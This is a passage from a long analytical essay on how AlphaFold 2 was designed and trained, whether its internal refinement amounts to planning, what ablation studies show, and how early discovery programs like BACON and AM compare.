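The designers' answer was frame aligned point error, or FAPE. They attached a frame to each amino acid, meaning a set of axes that moves and turns with it. FAPE measures the position of every atom from every one of these frames, in the predicted structure and in the true one, and averages the differences:

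$$\mathrm{FAPE} = \frac{1}{Z}\cdot\frac{1}{N_f N_a}\sum_{i=1}^{N_f}\sum_{j=1}^{N_a}\min\left(d_{\max},\ \left\lVert T_i^{-1}\circ x_j - (T_i^{*})^{-1}\circ x_j^{*}\right\rVert\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the predicted position of atom $j$, $T_i$ is the predicted frame of amino acid $i$, and a star marks the true version of each. A frame $T = (R, t)$ consists of a rotation $R$ and a position $t$, and applying it to a point $x$ gives $Rx + t$. Applying the inverse, $T_i^{-1}\circ x_j$, gives the position of atom $j$ as measured from amino acid $i$. The double bars mean the distance between the predicted and true versions of that measured position. $N_f$ and $N_a$ are the numbers of frames and atoms. The cap, $d_{\max}$, limits how much any single error can count and is normally 10 angstroms. $Z$, also 10 angstroms, scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

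If three amino acids, A, B and C, lie in a straight line, spaced 4 angstroms apart, and only the central carbon atom of each counts, then the three frames and three atoms give nine distances to average.

Suppose the prediction puts all three atoms in the right place but rotates B a quarter turn in the plane. Measured from A or C, all three positions are correct. Measured from B, atom A should be at $(-4, 0)$ but comes out at $(0, 4)$, an error of $\sqrt{4^2 + 4^2} \approx 5.66$ angstroms. Atom C is off by the same amount in the opposite direction. The nine errors add up to 11.3 angstroms and average 1.26, and dividing by 10 gives a FAPE of 0.126.

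| Mistake in the prediction | Sum of the nine distances (Å) | FAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Whole structure upside down | 0 | 0 |
| B given a quarter turn | 11.3 | 0.126 |
| C moved 3 Å sideways | 12 | 0.133 |
| C moved 30 Å sideways | 40, after the cap | 0.444 |
| C moved 300 Å sideways | 40, after the cap | 0.444 |

The designers built several judgments into this formula. Turning one amino acid the wrong way, even with every atom in the sum correctly placed, raises the loss about as much as putting another amino acid 3 angstroms out of place. The direction matters to biologists because it determines where the side chain points, and side chains do much of the protein's chemistry. FAPE also distinguishes a protein from its mirror image. As the blogger Quinn points out, reflection preserves every distance between atoms, so a loss that uses only those distances gives both the same value.

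Because of the cap, a hopelessly misplaced piece gets no larger a penalty than a badly misplaced one. Beyond the cap, according to the documentation of a reimplementation, MindSpore's *mindsponge.metrics.frame aligned point error*, the gradient is zero, so training gets no signal about which way to move that piece. Hayduk explains that the cap keeps a few very large errors from outweighing everything else, and that DeepMind removed it for the backbone in a tenth of the training batches. CASP's scoring is similarly lenient towards half-right structures.

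Jumper thought FAPE was one of the early breakthroughs, and more important than some parts that outsiders admired. The designers applied it to the structure after each of the eight rounds of moves, so the network had to produce a reasonable structure every time. If they had scored only the final structure, the network could have used the early rounds for any intermediate calculation.

### Training on measured and predicted structures

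The training structures came from the PDB and all dated from before May 2018. The program cut each protein down to a stretch of 256 amino acids, ran the network on it, computed the loss, and used gradient descent to adjust the network's numbers. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each number would raise or lower the loss, then moves the number a little in the direction that lowers it. This first stage used about 10 million examples and took around a week on 128 processor cores. Fine-tuning on longer stretches took four more days. Besides FAPE, the loss had some smaller terms, including ones for the hidden alignment entries, the confidence scores and, during fine-tuning, broken chemical bonds.

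DeepMind then used the network to make more training data. An initial version predicted structures for 355,993 sequences, most of which had no measured structure, and the researchers kept the confident predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from these predictions and 25% from the PDB.

The new network could learn from the initial version's predictions because it was given less information. The initial version had the full alignment for each protein, while its successor was trained to predict the same structure from thinned-out alignments and shortened sequences. Jumper and colleagues report that this improved accuracy considerably. The method also complicates the pipeline reply a little, because most of the examples in the final training run were predicted structures rather than measured ones. But the initial version had learned from the PDB,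 and people decided to make the new examples and chose which to trust.

### How the researchers found the design

People arrived at this design by testing ideas rather than deriving it from a theory of proteins. Jumper told Machine Learning Street Talk that a machine-learning researcher looks at the data, forms a hypothesis, tries it and measures the result. "Nine times out of 10, you find out you're wrong," he said, and he considered that a very good rate.

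Some of the useful surprises came from removing parts of the network. Perhaps six months or a year into the work on AlphaFold 2, the network processed the pair table with a mixture of attention and convolutions, a standard image-recognition technique that combines neighbouring cells. Somebody then deleted the convolutions without replacing them, and the smaller network was more accurate, which Jumper said doesn't normally happen. The team also kept some parts because they could not improve them. By October 2018 they had a version of the attention mechanism used in the structure module. They tried for a while to make it better, found that this did not help AlphaFold, and moved on.

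Jumper compared the result to a baseball team winning with 18 doubles instead of one or two home runs. If we take his numbers more literally than he meant them, 18 successes at a rate of one in ten would need about 180 experiments. That is manageable if the team can measure each change separately and keep the good ones. If they had to find all 18 before seeing any improvement, there would be far too many combinations to try. The researchers could work this way because they had a trustworthy measure. When newer PDB structures became available, they gave up the extra training data and kept those structures for testing, so that they could tell whether their ideas worked.

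The researchers predicted, often wrongly, which change would bring them closer to accurate structures, and chose what to try on that basis. This fits the definition of consequentialist cognition well enough. They broke up the chain because they understood why a long chain of joints is hard to optimise, and they added recycling because they could see that hard proteins needed more computation. Over time they also learned what tended to fail. One rule they arrived at was never to put a one-dimensional representation of the protein near the Evoformer where a two-dimensional one could go. A sceptic could say that being wrong nine times in ten is closer to natural selection than to planning. This is partly right, since the researchers often didn't know which change would help and had to measure the results, but they had reasons for what they proposed, whereas mutations are random.

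AlphaFold 2 was also hard to build. After reading the paper, AlQuraishi estimated that academic groups would have needed at least five or six years to develop it.

### Is the refinement a kind of planning?

One step in AlphaFold 2 resembles planning because it generates candidates, predicts how good each one is, and picks the best. DeepMind trained five versions of the network, each of which produces a structure and a confidence score for a given protein, and the program returns the structure with the highest score. But people wrote this step, and it amounts to sorting five numbers. The scores predict how well each structure fits the protein, and choosing one structure over another has no effect on the protein itself.

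The refinement inside the network is a more serious candidate. Jumper and colleagues froze the trained network and fitted a separate structure module to each of its 48 blocks, so that they could read off a structure at every stage. With the three recycling passes, this gave 192 intermediate structures for each protein. For LmrP, a protein of 408 amino acids, the parts had the right structure within the first few blocks. For ORF8, the network repeatedly rearranged whole sections of the protein and needed nearly its full depth to reach the final structure. Jumper and colleagues write that the network "searches and rearranges" in this case.

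Jumper said that this gradual refinement came from training and that the team had not programmed it. This is only partly surprising, because the team had scored the structure module at every round and trained the network to improve on its own output. But nobody specified the order seen in the intermediate structures, where the network settles local pieces first and then fits them together.

The best case for calling this planning starts from the three things Yudkowsky and Soares say a planner needs: a model of the world, a search through possibilities, and something that evaluates them. AlphaFold seems to have at least two of these. It has learned a lot about how proteins fit together, and it appears able to tell good structures from bad ones even when it could not have found the good ones itself. When researchers gave it thousands of candidate structures without any alignment, its confidence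 scores helped rank them more accurately than programs built for the purpose. On the same proteins, with neither an alignment nor a candidate to start from, its predictions were poor. One reading is that the alignment gets the network into roughly the right region of possible structures, and the later layers then improve the structure according to a learned standard of what a protein should look like.

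AlQuraishi went further, though he said he was speculating. In the structure module, each amino acid generates a set of points in space, and attention between two amino acids depends partly on how close their points are. He suggested that when a fragment's position is uncertain, the network might scatter these points widely, find a match, and then narrow in on it in the next round. That would be a form of search, and it would explain why proteins with few relatives, such as ORF8, take so long.

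On this view, AlphaFold is a planner in a very small domain, like a chess program. It also meets a version of the behaviourist test for wanting, because it reaches much the same structure whether it starts with a good hint from a related protein or no hint.

Against this view, many calculations also approach an answer in steps. To find the square root of 2, one can start with a guess, divide 2 by it, and average the guess and the result. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. Each of these steps improves on the last, and the method works from almost any positive starting point, but it doesn't consider alternatives or prefer one future to another. The intermediate structures of ORF8 are compatible with a process like this. They show one structure changing over time, but don't show the network holding two candidates and rejecting one.

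The first AlphaFold had a more explicit search than AlphaFold 2. Its network predicted distances between amino acids, and a separate program then adjusted the structure by gradient descent until it fitted those distances (Senior 2020). AlphaFold 2 dropped the separate search and was much more accurate. The search may have moved inside the network, as a defender of the planning thesis could reply, but any search in either system was for the best description of a shape the protein already had.

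AlphaFold does not forecast the effects of its choices, as a chess program must because each move changes what the opponent can do. When AlphaFold shifts an amino acid in an intermediate structure, it changes the numbers passed to the next layer, not the real protein. It outputs only the finished structure, without comparing what would happen if it gave different answers. If a technician mistypes the sequence, AlphaFold returns a structure for the sequence as typed.

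In his interview, Jumper drew a related distinction between predicting what a measurement will show and controlling it, which means making it come out as you want, for example at 17. AlphaFold predicts what a laboratory would find. If the laboratory finds something else, the prediction was wrong, whereas a planner that missed its target would have a reason to change the world until it matched the target.

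Training adjusted AlphaFold's 93 million parameters to reduce the loss, and some people would say the real optimising happened there. But gradient descent follows the local slope and does not forecast where its steps will lead.

On the evidence so far, AlphaFold 2 does not carry out consequentialist cognition, and the third premise of the case against the planning thesis stands. That evidence is mostly about the network's intermediate structures, and much less about how it gets from one to the next. Nielsen wrote in 2023 that, as far as he knew, researchers had only casually examined AlphaFold's inner workings. If they found that it keeps several possible folds of ORF8, scores them and discards the low-scoring ones, the comparison with a chess program would be much stronger, but the folds would still be descriptions of a protein, not actions.

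People can make AlphaFold part of a planner. A researcher who wants a protein of a certain shape can alter a sequence, run AlphaFold, compare the predicted shape with the desired one, and repeat until the two match. The network still does the same calculation as before. The researcher supplies the target, and the comparison happens outside the network.

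## How much of the human contribution could be taken away?

If people's work was the main reason for AlphaFold's success, taking that work away should ruin the predictions. Many experiments bear on this. In some, called ablations, researchers removed one part of the system, trained what was left, and measured how much accuracy it lost. In others, they retrained the network on a fraction of the data or tried it on molecules with little data to learn from.

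### Removing parts of the design

Jumper and colleagues trained several weakened versions of AlphaFold 2. They scored each one on 87 pieces of protein from the 2020 CASP contest and on 2,261 newer PDB structures that bore little resemblance to known ones.

Jumper recalled on Machine Learning Street Talk that removing almost any single component did little damage. Giving the network only the correlations between pairs of positions, instead of the full alignment, lowered its score by one or two GDT points, out of the 30 or so by which it had beaten the first AlphaFold. Removing the structure module's geometric attention, which relates amino acids to each other using their positions in space, lowered the score by two or two and a half points. Many outsiders had credited AlphaFold's success to this part because it is equivariant, meaning that it treats a protein the same way however the protein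 is turned. AlQuraishi had expected less from it than most people had, but he still called the small effect "shocking" in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*.

The biggest loss came when the team removed both the geometric attention and recycling, the step that feeds the network's output back in. Jumper put the loss at 12 to 15 points, about half of the lead over the first AlphaFold. He explained that the team had faced many problems and "solved most of them two ways", so either solution could make up for the absence of the other. A small loss from removing one part is therefore weak evidence that the part did little.

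The effect of recycling alone is less clear. AlQuraishi thought that removing only recycling left the network almost as accurate, whereas Jumper and colleagues write that it "contributes markedly to accuracy". Averages can also hide large effects on difficult proteins. AlQuraishi points out that accuracy on proteins with few known relatives fell substantially when the network was trained without the task of filling in hidden alignment entries.

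Some of what people added turned out to be unnecessary. For the 2020 contest, DeepMind ran the main part of the network several times on each protein, each time with a different random selection from the alignment. Jumper and colleagues later found that a single run was about as accurate and eight times faster.

The team used the ablations to design AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, which also predicts how proteins bind other molecules, such as drugs and DNA. The intermediate structures had shown that, after the first few layers, AlphaFold 2 mostly worked on geometry and made little further use of the evolutionary evidence. So the team confined the alignment to a few layers and used a simpler block for the rest, and the predictions improved. They also dropped equivariance and replaced the structure module with a diffusion model, which learns to recover the positions of atoms displaced by random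 noise.

The AlphaFold 3 team removed some of AlphaFold 2's specialized components and got a better system, which counts against the idea that the researchers' insight lay in those components. But people chose what to remove, because their own experiments suggested it would help, so simplifying the design took the same kind of planning as building it.

Apple's SimpleFold (2025) goes further, using a small variation on the transformer, the general-purpose design behind language models. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* describes it as simpler than AlphaFold and notes that it predicts structures without alignments. SimpleFold is good evidence that a structure predictor can do without most of the protein-specific design. However, Apple trained the largest version on measured structures and about 9 million structures predicted by earlier systems,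 so some of what DeepMind's researchers had built into AlphaFold probably reached SimpleFold through those predictions.

### Removing measured structures

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 without its training code, so Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues wrote their own, rebuilt the network and trained it from scratch (*OpenFold*, 2024). Their copy is a fair stand-in for the original. *OpenProteinSet* reports that the copy averaged 73.8 GDT points on 90 pieces of protein from the 2022 CASP contest, while AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6.

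They then retrained it on much smaller sets of structures. In some runs they chose protein chains at random. In others they removed whole families of shapes, using a standard classification of proteins by overall fold. In the most extreme runs, the network learned almost entirely from proteins made of helices, where the chain coils like a spring, or almost entirely from proteins made of sheets, where stretches of the chain lie side by side.

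The measure was lDDT, which checks whether atoms that are close together in the real protein are the right distances apart in the prediction. A perfect score is 1. The test set was nearly 200 recently published protein structures.

| Structures used for training | Mean lDDT |
|---|---|
| Full set (about 132,000 chains), longer training | 0.83 |
| 10,000 chains chosen at random | just over 0.81 |
| 1,000 chains chosen at random | 0.64 |
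| Half of the available folds | 0.79 |
| 5% of the available folds (about 2,000 chains) | 0.57 |
| Mostly helical proteins only | 0.69 |
| Mostly sheet proteins only | 0.71 |

Training on 10,000 protein chains gave nearly the same accuracy as training on the full set. At Jumper's figure for the cost per structure, determining their structures would have cost about $1 billion instead of $14 billion. Most of the crystallographers' work was therefore unnecessary for this level of accuracy, at least once someone had designed the system.

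Variety in the training data mattered more than quantity. Training on 1,000 randomly chosen chains gave better results than training on 2,000 chains from only 5% of the folds. This supports the Protein Structure Initiative's policy of filling gaps in the archive. Even so, the network did surprisingly well on shapes that were rare in its training data. The version trained on helical proteins put sheets in roughly the right places, though not precisely enough for standard software to recognise them. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the network learns mainly from local patterns rather than whole folds.

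They also compare the 1,000-chain version with the first AlphaFold, which trained on more than 100,000 chains and had a median lDDT of 0.62 at the 2018 contest. They call the newer design 100 times more data-efficient. The figure is rough, because the two scores come from different proteins and OpenFold had newer sequence databases, but it is consistent with the gap between the two AlphaFolds, which trained on the same structures. Both comparisons suggest that DeepMind's ideas contributed more than the number of structures did. That favours the narrower version of the pipeline reply, which counts only the people who were aiming at prediction.

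These results have two limits. First, Ahdritz and colleagues trained the small-data versions only briefly, and networks trained so briefly do not learn the rarer structural elements or become good at telling plausible structures from implausible ones. Second, DeepMind's researchers found their design by trying ideas on the full archive and keeping what worked. Retraining the finished design on 1,000 structures shows how much data that design needs, but not whether researchers could have found it with only those structures to experiment on.

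### Removing evolutionary information

Even the 1,000-chain version had an alignment of related sequences for each protein. Ahdritz and colleagues stress that these alignments contain a lot of information about structure. Some earlier programs used only alignments to work out which amino acids touch, without learning from any measured structures.

Jumper and colleagues tested how much AlphaFold 2 depended on its sequence data by rerunning it on the 2020 contest proteins without some of the databases. Leaving out BFD, the large collection of protein families built for the project, lowered the score by 0.4 GDT points on average. Leaving out MGnify, the collection from communities of microbes, lowered it by 0.7. Leaving out both lowered it by 6.1 points, compared with the 1.1 expected if the two losses simply added up. Each database had compensated for the absence of the other, just as parts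 of the network did.

Accuracy also fell less evenly than the average suggests. Scores for most proteins hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points, enough to turn a useful prediction into a poor one. This fits the threshold of about 30 related sequences, since a protein with thousands of known relatives can lose most of them and still have more than 30.

ESMFold, which Meta released in 2022, needs no alignment to make a prediction. It uses a protein language model trained to fill in hidden amino acids in millions of separate sequences, much as an ordinary language model is trained to predict words. The review *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* recommends language models for very large jobs and for proteins that have no alignment. For a single protein, it recommends using AlphaFold 2 and putting more effort into the alignment.

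So people can do without the alignment, usually with some loss of accuracy, but ESMFold still relies on evolutionary information. That information enters earlier, because its language model was trained on related sequences and could store their shared patterns in its parameters. Biologists still had to collect those sequences.

Designed proteins are a harder test because they have no natural relatives. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, Outeiral (2026), a computational biologist who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper, reports that they are nevertheless among AlphaFold's great successes. Outeiral says the success rate of new designs rose about tenfold within months once designers could check them with AlphaFold before making them in a laboratory.

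Antibodies are similar. The body makes them by shuffling and mutating genes to get as much variety as possible, so evolution leaves little useful signal in the parts that vary. Yet in one study from David Baker's group, AlphaFold 3's confidence scores separated successful antibody designs from failures with an AUROC of 0.86, which means a randomly chosen success would score higher than a randomly chosen failure 86 per cent of the time.

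Outeiral thinks AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape without evolutionary information when there are few shapes to choose between. Protein designers favour simple, stable folds, and antibody designers usually leave only a few loops of the chain uncertain, so what the network has learned about how proteins should look is enough to pick the right shape. If he is correct, human designers narrow the search for designed proteins, as the alignment does for natural ones. That narrowing is a human contribution in the pipeline reply's sense, but for natural proteins the record of evolution can replace it.

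### Molecules with less to learn from

Outeiral's main argument is that there is a limit to what AlphaFold and its successors can do. He believes they depend so heavily on coevolution, the linked changes in amino acids that touch, that they have "largely learned protein genealogy" and much less physics. If so, they should do badly where coevolution provides little information or where the right answer doesn't resemble anything in the training data.

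Proteins that switch between two folds are a good test because the two shapes share one sequence. AlphaFold 2 sometimes predicts both. It might derive the second shape from general principles or reproduce it from its training data. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* checked a set of these proteins against the list of structures used to train OpenFold and found all of them on it.

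Bryant and Noé trained a version of AlphaFold 2, called CFold, on a set that left out the proteins' alternative shapes. It predicted 57 per cent of those shapes correctly, according to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*. These successes involved small or moderate changes, such as one section of a protein turning relative to another. Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, used CFold to test more drastic changes. They examined eight fold-switching proteins from six families, and the network generally failed when the second fold was missing from its training set. So AlphaFold 2's design can generalise to modest variations on a known shape, but its predictions of a completely different second fold seem to depend on that fold being in the training set.

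AlphaFold 3 and similar models have a different weakness with drug-like molecules. Outeiral describes an experiment in which Masters and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models on CDK2, an enzyme that binds the small molecule ATP in a pocket. They changed every amino acid lining the pocket to glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed the side chains that hold ATP in place. All four models still put ATP where it had been. The researchers then changed the same amino acids to phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket. The models still put ATP inside, even though its atoms overlapped with the protein's.

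A model that had learned how molecules push and pull on each other should have moved the ATP. These models seem instead to have learned that proteins like CDK2 hold ATP in that place. The experiment used deliberately unnatural proteins, so it is better evidence of what the models learned than of how often they fail in ordinary use. Outeiral also gives a realistic case, involving two candidate drugs for the same protein. One has an extra methyl group, a carbon atom with three hydrogens, which twists the molecule into a better fit and makes it 250 times as potent. When he ran the two through a recent model, Boltz-2, it missed the twist and predicted nearly the same position for both.

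RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds into complicated shapes, shows what happens when measured structures are scarce. The PDB held only 1,664 RNA structures when Ahdritz and colleagues wrote their paper. CASP first included RNA in 2022, two years after AlphaFold 2's victory. The four best groups did not use deep learning, and the groups that did made significantly worse predictions. In 2024, the best groups were again human experts rather than automatic programs, and accuracy depended largely on whether somebody had already measured a closely related structure.

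This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the OpenFold experiment, in which 1,000 protein structures were enough for reasonable predictions. One likely explanation is that the protein network had a well-tested design and good alignments, while RNA researchers were still looking for both. In any case, people who knew the subject still did better where machines had less data to learn from.

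High scores on RNA can also be misleading. *Sequence similarity governs generalizability of de novo deep learning models* studied the easier problem of predicting which units in an RNA chain pair up. A network with about 960,000 parameters scored nearly 0.985 out of 1 when the test molecules were drawn at random from the same collection as the training molecules. According to the paper, how well such networks generalise depends on how similar the new sequences are to the training sequences.

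The ceiling Outeiral describes may not be permanent. He reports that IsoDDE, a 2026 system from DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs, roughly doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar combinations of proteins and drugs. He cannot tell from outside the company whether the improvement came from a better model or from private data. Isomorphic has raised about $2.6 billion, while training AlphaFold 2 would cost around $80,000 in computing time at 2026 prices. If he is right that progress has slowed despite the extra money, human effort was never enough without the evolutionary record.

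### What a system depends on, and where the planning happened

No single part of AlphaFold 2's design was essential, and neither were most of the measured structures it was trained on. People can also replace the alignment, although every system that predicts natural proteins well still uses evolutionary sequences at some stage. It mattered more that the structures were varied and that each of the main design problems had at least one solution.

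None of these experiments removed the choice of problem or the means of recognising a right answer. Every weakened network learned from structures that people had measured and trusted, and the researchers scored it against other measured structures. Without any standard of correctness, AlphaFold would have nothing to learn, so removing that standard would not be a useful ablation. We therefore learn least from these experiments about the human contributions that look most like planning.

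Even a complete set of ablations would show only what the predictions depend on, not where the thinking took place. Cutting the computer's power would reduce AlphaFold's accuracy more than any ablation, but supplying electricity involves no planning about proteins. Similarly, removing the sequences can reduce accuracy more than removing a clever piece of design, although nobody planned the information in them.

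The opposite mistake is to conclude that people did no planning because the trained network works without them. DeepMind has reportedly wound down the team that built AlphaFold 2. The team spent years working out what to try next, yet the trained network is exactly as accurate without them. To find out who planned, we have to look at what the people and the network each did, and whether they chose between actions by predicting the results. An ablation can't show this, because it measures only how much worse the answers get when something is removed.

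## Who else has said that people do the real thinking in machine discovery?

People made versions of the pipeline reply decades before AlphaFold. Starting in the 1970s, AI researchers wrote programs that recovered famous scientific laws and mathematical ideas, and critics answered that the programmers had done the important part beforehand. Those programs were small enough to follow step by step, so it is easier to see what their makers supplied than with a network of 93 million parameters.

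### BACON and Kepler's third law

Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues developed the program BACON between 1978 and 1990. They named it after Francis Bacon, the philosopher who hoped to reduce discovery to a method. Simon thought that scientific discovery was ordinary problem solving, a search through possible answers guided by rules of thumb. A program that found real laws would be evidence for this.

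One of its successes was Kepler's third law, published in 1619. The law states that $D^3/P^2$ is the same for every planet, where $D$ is the planet's average distance from the Sun and $P$ is the time it takes to orbit the Sun.

The first version of BACON worked with a handful of rules. Alai (2004), in *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism*, describes them, and three are enough for this law:

- If a quantity has the same value in every row of the table, treat it as a constant.
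- If two quantities increase together, calculate their ratio.
- If one increases while the other decreases, calculate their product.

The modern figures for the four inner planets come from *Rediscovering Kepler's Third Law* (Wolfram, 2019). Distances are in multiples of Earth's distance from the Sun, and periods are in years.

| Planet | $D$ | $P$ | $D/P$ | $D^2/P$ | $D^3/P^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
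| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.607 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 1.000 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.234 | 1.000 |

$D$ and $P$ increase together, so the program calculates $D/P$. $D/P$ decreases as $D$ increases, so it multiplies them to get $D^2/P$. $D^2/P$ increases as $D/P$ decreases, so it multiplies those to get $D^3/P^2$. Every value of $D^3/P^2$ is 1.000, so the program takes this constant relationship as its law.

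None of the rules are specific to planets, and the same program recovered Boyle's law from the pressures and volumes of a gas, and Galileo's law of uniform acceleration from times and distances. It was more openly a search than anything in AlphaFold 2, since it generated candidate formulas and tested each against a target, a column of values that doesn't vary. The critics mostly accepted the search but objected to the table of data.

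### Choosing what goes in the table

BACON started with two columns of numbers, the planets' distances and periods, because somebody had already decided that these were worth comparing and that colour, brightness and number of moons were not. In *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) made BACON a leading example of what was wrong with much of AI. They argued that making sense of raw data is fundamental to thinking, and that programs like BACON skip it by starting from representations that people have coded by hand. They also rejected the idea that another program could prepare the table for BACON, because they thought that perceiving a situation cannot be separated from reasoning about it, even in principle.

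The history of Kepler's third law supports them. Kepler had the necessary observations for seventeen years before he found the law. By his own account, the idea came to him on 8 March 1618, he rejected it after a faulty calculation, and it came back on 15 May. In *Models of Scientific Discovery*, a historical critique of BACON, Heeffer argues that Kepler started from his belief that God had arranged the universe by geometry and harmony. He took proportions from geometry and music and checked whether the planets matched them, rather than looking for patterns in a table.

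Heeffer also accuses BACON's makers of arranging matters so that the program would find what they already knew. The first version did not even get real planets. It got three invented ones, at distances of 1, 4 and 9 with periods of 1, 8 and 27, and its makers admitted that these figures "were contrived to fit Kepler's law exactly". Heeffer points out that another formula fits them just as well:

$$P = \frac{11}{60}D^2 + \frac{17}{12}D - \frac{3}{5}$$

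BACON returned Kepler's law instead because its rules were about products and ratios. The objection is fair for the invented planets, since some formula of this kind passes through almost any three points. It is weaker for real planets, because Heeffer's formula gives Mercury a year of about minus nine days. A later version of BACON did work with six real planets, but it started from their changing positions in the sky, and Heeffer found no such table in the book where Kepler announced the law.

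His best example is the sine law, which describes how much light bends when it enters water. BACON recovered this law too, but in one version its makers "simply told the system to examine the sines", which gave it most of the answer. For centuries the standard figures were those of Ptolemy, who measured the bending in the second century. For light entering water at 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees, his table gives 8, 15.5, 22.5 and 29 degrees, and each increase is exactly half a degree smaller than the one before. Real light doesn't follow such a regular pattern. Somebody had smoothed the figures, probably by a method that Babylonian astronomers used for their tables. Heeffer found that a simple quadratic formula, rather than the sine law, fits them perfectly. A program working from the historical data would therefore have discovered how the figures were smoothed. AlphaFold could easily have had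 the same trouble if the curators of the Protein Data Bank had been less careful.

Simon and Langley had partly answered this criticism before Chalmers and colleagues published it. In *Data-Driven and Expectation-Driven Discovery of Empirical Laws* (1982), Langley, Bradshaw and Simon wrote that they meant BACON to show how scientific discoveries might occur, not to reproduce their historical details, and that it described regularities without explaining them. According to *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, BACON.3 could detect and ignore irrelevant variables. Its users could therefore supply extra variables, but they still had to include the relevant ones.

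BACON could also add its own column to the data table. In one test, Langley and colleagues gave it three batteries and three wires, identified only by letters, and the current for each pairing. With battery A, the wires carried currents of 3.4763, 4.8763 and 3.0590, and the program stored these numbers as a new property of the wires. With battery B, every current was 1.1444 times the stored number, and with battery C, 1.6003 times. Physicists call this property conductance, and nobody had put it in the table. This counts against the claim that people supplied all the concepts. But people had still told the program which objects were batteries and which were wires, and they had calculated the currents from Ohm's law instead of measuring them.

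Simon also tested people. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon (1990) gave 14 volunteers the planetary distances and periods without saying what the numbers were. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close, using rules of thumb similar to BACON's. Simon could take this as evidence that BACON searched as people do. The result also supports the critics, because if four people in fourteen can find the law once they have the table, the search was not what delayed Kepler. The comparison is a little unfair to Kepler, since modern volunteers have already seen laws with squares and cubes.

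If Chalmers and colleagues are right, people contributed to BACON's discoveries mostly through perception, by seeing which features of the world belong together. They did not say that people had done the planning. Their objection therefore supports the general idea that people did the hard part, but it does not by itself support the planning thesis.

### AM, and what its notation supplied

Douglas Lenat's program AM, from the mid-1970s, seemed to do some of what BACON left to people. It started with about 100 basic concepts, such as sets and lists, and about 250 rules for making new concepts and proposing things to investigate. It used its rules to rank the proposals by interest and worked on the highest-ranked ones. In this way it arrived at whole numbers, multiplication, prime numbers and the theorem that every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way.

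AM chose what to work on next, but it used Lenat's standard for what was interesting. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that AM's techniques were "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". Such obscurity is poor reporting, and it also makes credit hard to assign, because readers who cannot tell what a program did cannot tell how much its author did.

Lenat admitted some sloppiness in his account but defended the program. He traced much of its power to a low level, where it wrote and tried out tiny programs in the language Lisp. In 1984 he and John Seely Brown gave a fuller explanation. Lisp, they said, suits mathematics so well that a small change to a short Lisp program often produces another meaningful mathematical idea. For example, two lists are equal if their first items match and the remaining lists are equal. Without the part about first items, this definition tests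 whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of a number.

According to this diagnosis, AM did well partly because good ideas were close together in the space it searched. People had created that space by designing Lisp, but not so that a program could find prime numbers. AlphaFold similarly relied on the work of crystallographers, few of whom were thinking of prediction.

### Did the programs discover anything?

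According to Alai, the philosopher Donald Gillies objected that BACON and similar programs had not made discoveries, because they found only laws that people already knew. Gillies contrasted them with programs that had produced new results, and one of his examples was about proteins.

In 1991 a program called GOLEM worked out rules for predicting a protein's secondary structure, the local pattern of coils and strands, from its sequence. One rule predicted a coil called an alpha helix at a position if the amino acid there and six of its neighbours all met certain conditions. For instance, the amino acid at that position had to be large and neither aromatic nor lysine. Gillies called such rules new laws of nature.

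Alai was doubtful because the rules were very narrow, failed about 20 per cent of the time, and might only record correlations. Outeiral makes a similar complaint, that AlphaFold has learned the genealogy of proteins more than their physics. This is a complaint about the kind of knowledge AlphaFold has, and it doesn't show that the predictions are somebody else's work. Even if BACON only returned answers its makers already had, AlphaFold has correctly predicted many structures that nobody had measured.

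### What somebody has to supply

Langley (1998), in *The Computer-Aided Discovery of Scientific Knowledge*, identified five steps at which developers or users can influence what a discovery program does. Earlier writers had criticised such intervention, and Langley himself had treated the human role as an embarrassment, but he now recommended more of it. He described seven new discoveries that researchers had made with computers and published in the scientific literature, and he set out what people had done in each. He accepted that people shape the result, which is about as close as he came to answering the charge that people had prepared BACON's data.

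*Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery* (Langley, 2024) defines the task of discovery partly by the data, knowledge of the field and space of possible answers that the searcher starts with. A search for an equation also needs a starting point, ways to make new candidates, a way to judge them and a rule for stopping. The same list applies to the training of AlphaFold 2.

| What the search needs | BACON and Kepler's law | Training AlphaFold 2 |
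|---|---|---|
| Data | Distances and periods | Measured structures and aligned sequences |
| Knowledge of the field | Almost none | A design for how information about amino acids flows |
| Possible answers | Products and ratios of columns | All settings of the network's numbers |
| Starting point | The two original columns | An untrained network |
| New candidates | Multiply or divide two columns | Gradient descent |
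| Judging candidates | Is the column constant? | The loss function |
| Stopping | The first constant column | The researchers end the training |

People filled in every row for both systems, but they put very different amounts of thought into them. BACON's makers deliberately kept their rules general so they would work in many fields. DeepMind's researchers spent years on the design and loss function for one problem. *Two Kinds of Knowledge in Scientific Discovery* (Bridewell and Langley, 2010) associates searches that use little knowledge with finding descriptive laws, and searches that use a lot of knowledge with building explanations. AlphaFold 2 falls between the two, because its makers put a lot of knowledge into a system that describes structures without explaining how they form.

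### Easy problems and hard ones

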